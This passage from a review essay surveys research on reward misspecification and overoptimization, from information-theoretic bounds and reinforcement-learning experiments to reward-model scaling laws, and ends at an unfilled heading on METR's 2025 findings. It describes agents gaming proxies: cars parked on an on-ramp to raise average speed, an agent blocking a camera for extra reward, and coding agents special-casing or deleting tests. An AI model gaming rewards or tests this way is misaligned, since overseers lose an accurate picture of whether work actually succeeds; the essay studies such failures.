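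The theory has two reference points. *Contemporary value* is the best that a policy can achieve if it is chosen without any information about the environment or what people want. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and then does nothing. *Primordial value* is what results when a system with knowledge of the environment fully optimizes the best objective that is unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be far worse than contemporary value, since the system would rearrange the world for arbitrary ends. They place a *safety threshold* between the two and call performance below it catastrophic.

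The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, and then a system that did slightly worse than having no system would count as a catastrophe. A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), deals with this by introducing degrees of catastrophe. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people worse off than having no robot, but the loss is tiny compared with the difference between the present world and one that bears no relation to human preferences.

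The last ingredient is *attainability*, the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring about a particular outcome. The designers fix the objective without knowing which outcomes will be attainable, so attainability is averaged over the environments that might turn up. Let *p* be the highest such average for any outcome, *T* the safety threshold and *q* a baseline equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. If the system reaches the threshold, the objective must carry at least this many bits of information about what people want:

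$$\frac{1}{p}\left[T\log_2\frac{T}{q}+(1-T)\log_2\frac{1-T}{1-q}\right].$$

The expression in brackets is a KL divergence, which measures how much information it takes to do better than an unrelated objective in one situation. The factor 1/*p* reflects the number of situations that the designers must prepare for. In a simplified version of the proof, every possible outcome receives a random label from 1 to 1/*p*, and only the outcomes with one particular label will be attainable. The designers don't know which label that will be, so the objective has to rank a safe outcome highest within nearly every label's set of outcomes. Since the labels are unrelated, the objective needs separate information for each.

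Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe objective would need a prohibitive amount of information. Whether this follows depends on the numbers.

| Threshold *T* | Baseline *q* | Attainability *p* | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 60,000 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits |

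The first row comes to about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel, whereas developers train language models on many terabytes of text. This comparison makes the requirement look slightly easier to meet than it is, because the bound counts only information about what people want. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which would be expensive but feasible to collect.

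The third row shows that making the baseline 10,000 times smaller raises the requirement only about fourfold. Attainability has a much larger effect. With the first row's threshold and baseline, the requirement would not reach a terabyte until *p* fell to about one in 3.4 trillion.

In the grid example, where an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, Marklund and colleagues estimate far larger quantities. They say that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a plan for every contingency would list millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes. By their own calculation, though, the expression in brackets grows with the information needed to identify a safe outcome rather than the length of its full description. That information depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, identifying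 a safe one would take about 10 bits, however long its description. It would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion.

That has some basis, since nearly all strings of a trillion random characters are noise and hardly any would describe a functioning electricity grid. But a short rule can exclude most of the noise, and the theorem assumes that no such rule exists.

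### Whether values are independent across outcomes

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. Under this assumption, a system that learns a blackout on Tuesday would be bad can't infer anything about the value of a blackout on Wednesday. If values were really like this, nobody could learn them from examples.

The bound of 2.3 million bits depends on the assumption. Suppose instead that the value of every outcome is a weighted sum of 100 measurable features, and that each weight takes 32 bits to write down. The designers could then specify their goal perfectly in 3,200 bits, even if there were infinitely many outcomes and each was almost unattainable. Human values are surely more complicated than this, but the information needed to specify them depends on their complexity, which the number of outcomes doesn't measure.

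Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version. They divide the outcomes into groups, where outcomes in the same group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. The same formula then holds, with the attainability of a group replacing the attainability of a single outcome. They argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider for a deterministic environment, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, so the group is no more attainable than any one of its members.

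At the opposite extreme, suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million. Then at least one of them is attainable 63% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4.

The breadth of the groups determines which extreme is closer to the truth. An exact sequence of sensor readings over a year is practically unattainable, but some sequence without a blackout is attainable in almost any environment. But a year without blackouts could include many other things that people would hate, so the outcomes in that group don't all have the same value. The more things people care about, the narrower the groups have to be. The conclusion that safe objectives need too much information therefore holds only if people's values divide the possible outcomes into an enormous number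 of narrow, unrelated groups. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic forms of generalization to future work.

The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what the environment makes attainable. The later paper gives reasons to doubt this. Past human activity has shaped the present world to suit human preferences, and evolution has shaped some preferences, such as the need for oxygen, to suit the world. What is attainable from the present state is therefore some evidence of what people want.

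### Why limited capability can make the proxy useful

Even a proxy with too little information to be safe under full optimization can be useful to a weaker optimizer. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They begin with the policies that look best before anything is known about the environment, and choose among them with probabilities that favour a high proxy value:

$$P_\lambda(\pi)\;\propto\;P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}.$$

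Here *P*₀ gives every starting policy the same probability, *f̂*(*π*) is the expected proxy value of policy *π* in the actual environment, and *λ* is the optimization pressure. Maximizing the proxy with a penalty on KL divergence from *P*₀ gives the same result, with a larger *λ* meaning a weaker penalty. At *λ* = 0 the system gets the contemporary value. If all policies look equally good in advance, as Marklund and colleagues expect in the cases that interest them, raising *λ* without limit leads back to full optimization.

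The law is that for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a positive level of pressure at which the system does better than the contemporary value. This requires only that some starting policies be better than others. The proof uses a proxy made by multiplying the true reward by a small number *η* and adding random noise. The noise is as likely to favour a bad policy as a good one, so at very low pressure its effects cancel out, leaving only the effect of the small true component. When the pressure *λ* is close to 0, the average true value rises at a rate of *η* times the variance of true value among the starting policies.

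Since this rate is positive, some amount of pressure must help, but the gain may be tiny. With two starting policies worth 0.4 and 0.6 and *η* = 0.1, value rises by only 0.001 per unit of *λ* at first. By the same calculation, slight pressure helps whenever the proxy and true value correlate positively across the starting policies, and does harm when they correlate negatively. So evidence about how a system ordinarily behaves can justify some optimization, but a developer can't use the law or the information bound to work out how much pressure is too much.

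### How soon divergence comes, and what systems maximize

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe how a process ends but not how quickly it gets there. As Neth notes, the rate of decline depends on the path the system takes. In the example that starts at (3, 3), the system gives up *y* only when necessary and can make 80% of the possible gain in *x* before utility falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a wasteful system could instead destroy a large amount of an omitted feature for a negligible gain in the proxy, and utility would then fall from the start. A developer who knew only that the theorems applied could not tell how close present systems are to the point of decline.

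The theorems also concern systems that find the best option according to a fixed objective. Neth points out that philosophers dispute whether AI systems can be modelled as maximizers at all. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters, so it is not explicitly optimizing an objective while in use. It may still behave as if it were, and they leave the conditions for that to future research. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) treats some degree of misalignment in AI systems as unsurprising but requires separate reasons to expect the dramatic misalignment that would lead to disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results connect slight misalignment to the dramatic kind under complete optimization, where even a small omission from the objective can have extreme consequences. Their results do not establish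 whether a system would be safe if it had only learned habits that usually scored well in training.

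## Reinforcement-learning experiments with more capable agents

Theorems about complete optimization leave open whether a somewhat better agent does somewhat more harm. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic attempt to answer this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained reinforcement-learning agents of varying capability on deliberately flawed rewards, then scored each agent on a second reward that represented the intended goal.

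Their agents worked in four simulations. In the traffic simulation, the agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among many others that follow a model of human driving. In the COVID simulation, it receives daily test results and raises, lowers or maintains the level of social-distancing rules. In Riverraid, an Atari game, it flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies. In the glucose simulation, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

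Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies with three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions. An ontologically flawed proxy uses a different measure to capture the same goal, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a scope flaw covers too small an area or period, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. The table shows how the true reward changed as the agents' neural networks grew by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

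| Simulation | Flaw | Proxy | True reward in larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalizes acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalizes lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Ontological | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| COVID | Misweighting | Penalizes harm to health too little | No fall |
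| COVID | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Penalizes jerky movement too little | No fall |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Rewards survival and penalizes shooting | No fall |
| Glucose | Ontological | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Gradual fall |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them it dropped suddenly at a particular network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. True reward fell with one of the four misweighted proxies and three of the four ontological ones. That fits the theory that leaving something out is worse than giving it too little weight, but nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish it.

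### Blocking the on-ramp and flying without shooting

In the best-known case, average speed replaces commuting time as the reward. Cars must merge from an on-ramp onto a busy highway. Agents with small networks merge their cars, which slows the highway traffic slightly, while agents with large networks stop their cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway has to brake.

A made-up example shows how stopping cars on the ramp can raise the average speed. Suppose 40 cars are on the highway and 5 are on the ramp. If merging brings everyone to 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If the ramp cars stop and the highway cars do 25, the average rises to 22.2, although five cars never arrive. With more than 10 cars on the ramp, stopping them would lower the average instead. The ramp cars also have to remain stopped, because a car that hesitates and then merges lowers its own speed and still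 makes others brake. That may be why the behaviour changed abruptly.

In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before clear signs of an outbreak. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but incurred the political cost that the proxy ignored. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so treatment cost more overall. A designer could reasonably prefer either outcome. They count as failures because Pan and colleagues included political cost and treatment cost in the true reward.

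In one of the Riverraid cases, more capable agents did better on both the proxy and the true reward. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, a "pacifist" run, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Agents with larger networks steered better and survived much longer, which raised both rewards because the game also gives points for passing checkpoints. This happened even though the pacifist reward seems a worse proxy than average speed, since players score by destroying things. Some agents, however, found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level, which earned them a high pacifist reward without flying anywhere.

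### Other ways to make an agent more capable

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three ways besides network size. Longer training on Riverraid's misweighted proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it, so stopping early would have helped. The table shows no fall for that proxy because it covers only network size. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the agent's chosen accelerations to coarser or finer steps, and finer steps lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulation, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population, and the true reward fell slightly.

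With finer control and better information, however, agents earned about the same proxy reward in a way that happened to be worse for the goal. If they were more capable, they did not use the extra capability to score higher on the proxy. This is weaker evidence that capable agents exploit a proxy than the results for network size, where proxy reward generally rose as true reward fell.

Network size has its own weakness as a measure of capability because, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, larger networks can be harder to train. In the Atari experiments of *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), enlarging the whole network made agents perform worse. Size can bring large gains with a different method. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated bodies to reach commanded positions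 and found that performance often jumped at a critical number of layers. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself toward the target, while one with 16 layers walked there. In a maze, an agent with a 64-layer network collapsed at a wall, while one with 256 layers learned to vault over it. These experiments did not involve a flawed reward, so the jumps are evidence only that new behaviour can appear suddenly as networks grow. Whether such a jump hurts the intended goal depends on how the proxy scores the new behaviour.

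Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to study reward hacking, and three of the four sudden drops they reported come from the traffic simulation. The count of five in nine is therefore not an estimate of how often flawed rewards fail as agents improve.

### Correlation and detection

To test whether the proxies were bad from the start, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of an agent from the first 1% of training, and again for the trained agent. In most cases, the correlation was clearly positive at both points, though lower after training. It was negative in the merging case where the proxy was average speed.

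In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) got a different result for average speed because they studied a base policy that imitates human drivers. They compared the two rewards moment by moment and found that higher speed went with shorter commutes under this policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a designer who had studied ordinary traffic would have had good reason to trust the proxy.

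Laidlaw and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment, with five training runs per simulation. Agents trained on the proxy alone did much worse than the base policies. The true reward is negative in all three simulations, and theirs was about 25 times as negative as the base policy's in traffic, 8 times in glucose control and 2.4 times in the pandemic. In the glucose simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two rewards, making health the goal and cheap treatment the proxy. Training on the proxy still did harm, and few people would dispute that this outcome is a failure. But they did not vary capability, so their results confirm the harm but do not test for thresholds.

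The simulations have since become a standard benchmark for remedies. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use them to test a method that corrects a proxy using people's choices between pairs of runs. They argue that a proxy that leads to very bad behaviour may need correcting in only a few situations. That seems plausible for the on-ramp, where average speed is misleading mainly when cars stop permanently.

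A sudden drop is hard to foresee from the trend in smaller agents, so Pan and colleagues proposed a task in which a detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one to determine whether the unknown policy is aberrant. Their detectors compared the probabilities that the two policies assigned to each action. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen aberrant policy as more likely to be aberrant than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which is 50% for guessing. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Differences in actions are a poor guide to harm because a more skilful policy also acts differently from the trusted one.

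### Tests since 2025

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest later example of a threshold, though in a toy setting. An agent in a grid world is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can collect a second reward if it first blocks the camera that ends the episode. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimizes. With noisy guidance about which moves were good, the agent failed at short horizons, did the intended task at intermediate ones and blocked the camera at long ones.

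An agent can also shift sharply from a proxy to the intended goal. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for reaching a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise in a random place. In one representative run, the agent first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path, and finally it went straight to the cheese. The reward was correct throughout, so the corner was a proxy that the agent had learned and then dropped. Stopping early would have kept the proxy in place, the opposite of its effect in Riverraid.

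Elliott and colleagues explain such jumps with a theory of an idealized learner that trades reward against simplicity. Suppose a simple policy earns *δG* less reward per episode than a complex one, and the complex one is higher by *δλ* on a measure of complexity. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner switches to the complex policy after *n*\* episodes, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

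With *δλ* = 100 and *δG* = 0.1, the switch happens at about 9,100 episodes. With 1% fewer episodes, the odds favour the simple policy by more than 3,000 to 1, and with 1% more they favour the complex one about as strongly. Steadily growing experience can therefore change behaviour abruptly. It is still an open question how closely ordinary training follows the idealized learner. The formula concerns the amount of experience, so it does not explain thresholds in network size.

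Two experiments from 2026 kept the proxy fixed and optimized harder against it. The first, *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested planners that use a learned score to choose a robot's actions. On Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, a wider search raised the learned score and also raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%.

In the second, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026, *CriticHack*) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of an attempt. At first the robot succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14%. Training raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by about 11. When the reward was the simulator's own measure of task completion, the success rate rose by about 14 points and the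 wrong-drawer rate hardly changed. Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that the proxy was working.

The explanation uses the same exponential weighting by score as Goldilocks' law in the previous section. Under weak optimization pressure, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds that of competing outcomes. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, against 0.32 for all attempts. Both therefore became more common, and attempts that achieved little became rarer. Under strong pressure, the highest scores matter most. In a more restricted set-up where wrong-drawer attempts received the highest scores, training lowered the success rate.

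Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training on a second task, which was to stack a red cube while ignoring a decoy. They predicted that Robometer, the proxy, would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three cube arrangements. After training, the share of attempts that stacked the decoy had risen from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fallen from 18% to zero in the other two.

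As a check before training, the rule gave the right answer in all nine of their main studies, although they made two of the predictions afterward. It is more reliable than the detectors of 2022 partly because someone has to know which failure to look for and label it in the untrained robot's attempts. The untrained robot was already opening the wrong drawer 14% of the time, but a failure that appears only once an agent is capable enough, such as parking permanently on the ramp, might not occur in those first attempts.

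## Over-optimizing a learned reward model

A reward model is learned from people's judgements, unlike most proxies in the previous section, which were formulas that researchers wrote by hand. Tuning a language model against a reward model can exploit any mistake the reward model has learned. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Overoptimization* is the range in which further gains in score lower true quality.

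### Two ways to optimize against a reward model

Developers usually begin by training a language model on examples of good answers. This model, the starting policy, writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. The reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices according to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

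If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, it has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. In the last step, reinforcement learning tunes the policy on new prompts, using these scores as the reward. As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones people compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

*Best-of-n sampling* optimizes the same proxy without training the policy. The policy writes *n* answers, and a program returns the one with the highest score. Let *u* be the share of the policy's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, *u* is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of *n* it has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence from the starting policy is therefore

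$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This KL divergence is 0.64 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for *n* = 4, 3.17 for *n* = 64 and 5.91 for *n* = 1,000. It grows so slowly with *n* that best-of-*n* suits only small amounts of optimization. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall, and best-of-*n* would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to match that. Small amounts of optimization can still help a lot. With WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because best-of-64 let the model visit many more websites.

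### The scaling laws of 2022

Researchers need to judge a huge number of answers to see when true quality starts to fall, which is expensive if people do it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

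The gold score first rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score *R* measured from its starting level, these curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The coefficients *α* and *β* depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-*n* formula, quality peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and falls back to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, it falls back to that level at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

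Better proxies allowed more optimization. As the reward model grew, *α* and *β* changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its size, and for reinforcement learning, letting only *β* fall was enough to fit the results. More training data also helped, although reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

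In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues tuned policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small reward model, and found that the more capable policy did not over-optimize more. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from tuning, but the gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly identical. Results were similar with a large reward model. In a summary of the paper, the researchers called this "very preliminary evidence", since it rests on two policy sizes that differ by a factor of five. They also warned that the trends could break down once models are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which they thought their models could not do.

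KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. Plots of gold score against proxy score looked more alike for the two methods, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 experiments gave no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation *σ*. If the reward model learns from *M* comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of *K*, the average gain in true reward is at most

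$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The term *K* reflects the limits of selection. The best of *n* normal draws is about *σ*√(2 ln *n*) above the mean, and choosing it takes a divergence of about ln *n*. The other term comes from the limited data, since *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and, because the rewards are independent, contain no information about any others. So the policy can't do better than the best relevant answer among those 2*M*. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same form, with √*M* in place of *M*.

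A developer should therefore increase *K* only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, *K* can rise by about 2.3 nats under the upper bound, or by about 1.2 under the gain that the proof shows is achievable. For best-of-*n*, the useful number of candidates therefore grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of comparisons and at most in proportion to it.

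To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, which is at most about 8 nats of optimization. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score at any *n*. The table shows how well different formulas fit these peaks for the smallest proxy.

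| Peak gain grows with | Share of variation explained (*R*²) |
|---|---|
| √(ln *M*) | 0.992 |
| ln *M* | 0.990 |
| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

These results rule out fast growth but can't distinguish between the first two formulas. √(ln *M*) was a better fit for the two larger proxies, which were trained on labels without noise. If gains were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), 500 times as much data would raise them by only 40%. The law also fit fairly well when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

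The fits concern the height of the peak rather than the amount of optimization at which it occurs, so they support the rule for setting *K* only indirectly. The theorem also does not establish whether quality levels off or falls beyond that point. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a policy they train. The theorem relies on the same independence assumption as Marklund and colleagues' information bound.

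### Tuning without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. As in Goldilocks' law, the best policy for a reward *r* under a KL penalty of strength *β* has *π*(*y*) proportional to *π*₀(*y*)e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) for each answer *y*, where *π*₀ is the starting policy. Every policy therefore implies a reward of *β* ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)), up to a constant. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the formula predict people's choices.

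Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train on preference data without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as they let the model diverge further from the reference model. When the limit on divergence was loose, the best results often came after a quarter of the training data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4's judgements with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

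In these experiments, larger models over-optimized less. A model with 1 billion parameters deteriorated almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion did much better and hardly deteriorated at all with one of the three methods. The smaller model also relied more on summary length. But in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger model is both a more capable policy and a better proxy. The experiments therefore don't test the effect of greater capability when the proxy stays the same.

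### Accurate reward models can be poor teachers

Developers usually measure a reward model's quality by how often it picks the preferred answer from a fixed set of pairs. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) show in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that this measure can be misleading. Their judges were language models that compared two short stories. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote their reasoning first. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, provided the labels.

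At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the answer-only judges reached a higher peak score from the gold judge. Further training of a reasoning judge could also make it less effective for training policies. One version that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. They also measured agreement on stories written by people, whereas the judges had to evaluate the policy's own stories during policy training.

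Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model might rank every pair correctly but give all the answers nearly the same score, so reinforcement learning improves the policy only slowly. Experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) confirmed that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy within a given amount of training for this reason, and that even training on the true reward can be slower than training on a proxy. Best-of-*n* is unaffected because it uses only the ranking.

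Still, a much more accurate proxy can prevent a lot of exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to satisfy checklists of criteria for medical and scientific answers. A language model, the verifier, graded whether an answer met each criterion, and three frontier models later checked its grades. During medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak verifier but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving.

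### Larger policies since 2022

Some of these experiments also varied the size of the policy.

| Experiment | Policy sizes (parameters) | Proxy | Effect of a larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion | Fixed reward model | Peak at almost the same KL divergence |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 1 to 6.9 billion | Implied by the policy | Less overoptimization |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | Fixed weak verifier | Same rise in wrongly credited criteria |
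| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion | Fixed answer-only judge | Higher gold ratings |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 billion | Fixed reasoning judge | Higher peak, earlier decline |

The last row is the only evidence that larger policies peak and decline sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the run ended at about step 460. This is consistent with the 2022 result, which compares policies at equal KL divergence, because a larger policy may move further with each step. But someone who trains every policy for the same number of steps would still see the larger one decline more from its peak.

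*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how several risks change with scale and finds mixed evidence on overoptimization. One reason is that studies scale different things. A larger reward model usually helps, whereas a larger policy optimized against a fixed reward model has had little consistent effect. The policies studied are all small by 2026 standards.

### Repeated feedback and selection at the time of use

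Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model learns from the kind of answers it now scores. If the coefficients stay the same and a policy covers the distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the 2022 formula predicts a gain that is *βd* ln *k* larger than with a single round. A second round adds 0.69*βd*, but a fourth adds only 0.29*βd*.

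*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimization shrank with each round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third. The best method trained each reward model on all comparisons so far and restarted the policy from its original state each round. After one round, the policy's gold score fell below zero at a divergence of about 200 nats, while after four rounds it stayed positive. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as the formula assumes, did much worse. Each round lasted a fixed 6,000 steps, long enough for a policy to pass its peak, and a policy that had overoptimized seldom recovered even with a better reward model.

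With best-of-*n*, a developer can undo overoptimization by sampling fewer answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue that as *n* grows, true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once, which would make the right number of samples easy to find. They claim this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result, that true reward changes direction no more often as *n* grows than it does as an answer's rank increases.

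Suppose an answer that outscores a share *u* of the others has a true value of 0.4 + *u* − 2*u*¹⁰ + 2.87*u*¹⁰⁰. If the developer samples *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its average true value is 0.75 for *n* = 1, 0.79 for *n* = 2, 0.50 for *n* = 20 and 2.03 for *n* = 1,000. A developer who increased *n* only until this average first fell would choose *n* = 2.

Among the real reward models that Gui and colleagues tested, the failures on programming problems took two forms. Eurus-RM-7B chose a correct program most often at *n* = 2, and its success rate was 5.9 percentage points lower at *n* = 32. Three others, including Nemotron-340B despite its 340 billion parameters, did worse than random choice from the start.

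### What a synthetic judge misses

A gold reward model makes these experiments affordable, but they measure only how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data. Gao and colleagues note that this leaves out the difference between the labels and what people want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, for example, a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball. If the gold model makes the same mistake as the proxy, the gold score keeps rising. Shared mistakes are more likely when both models come from the same family, as with the GPT-3 models of 2022 and the Qwen3 story judges.

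The story experiment suggests how much a gold score can miss. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human stories, but that does not guarantee it can judge stories written to score well with a similar model. In one highly rated set from an answer-only judge, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger judge compare the two kinds of policy at their peaks, and it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

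In the checklist experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges who used the checklists preferred the trained policy, while judges without them preferred the model before training. This was true even when the policy was trained with the strong verifier. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. An experimenter who treated the checklist score as the gold standard would have recorded an improvement.

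## Whether more capable language models exploit their proxies more

Developers often train coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs, by rewarding them when their code passes automated tests. The tests are a proxy for working software. They apply the same check every time, which a learned reward model may not, but they cover only a few cases, and an agent may be able to read or change the test files.

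Suppose a user asks for a function that determines whether a number is prime, and the tests try it on 7, 9 and 10. A model that can't see the tests is unlikely to pass unless it gets the mathematics right. A model that can read the tests can store those three answers and ignore every other number, which programmers call special-casing. A model that can find and edit the test file can delete the checks. For the weakest of these models, the proxy (passing the tests) matches the goal (a correct function) only because the model has no other way to pass.

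### What METR found in 2025

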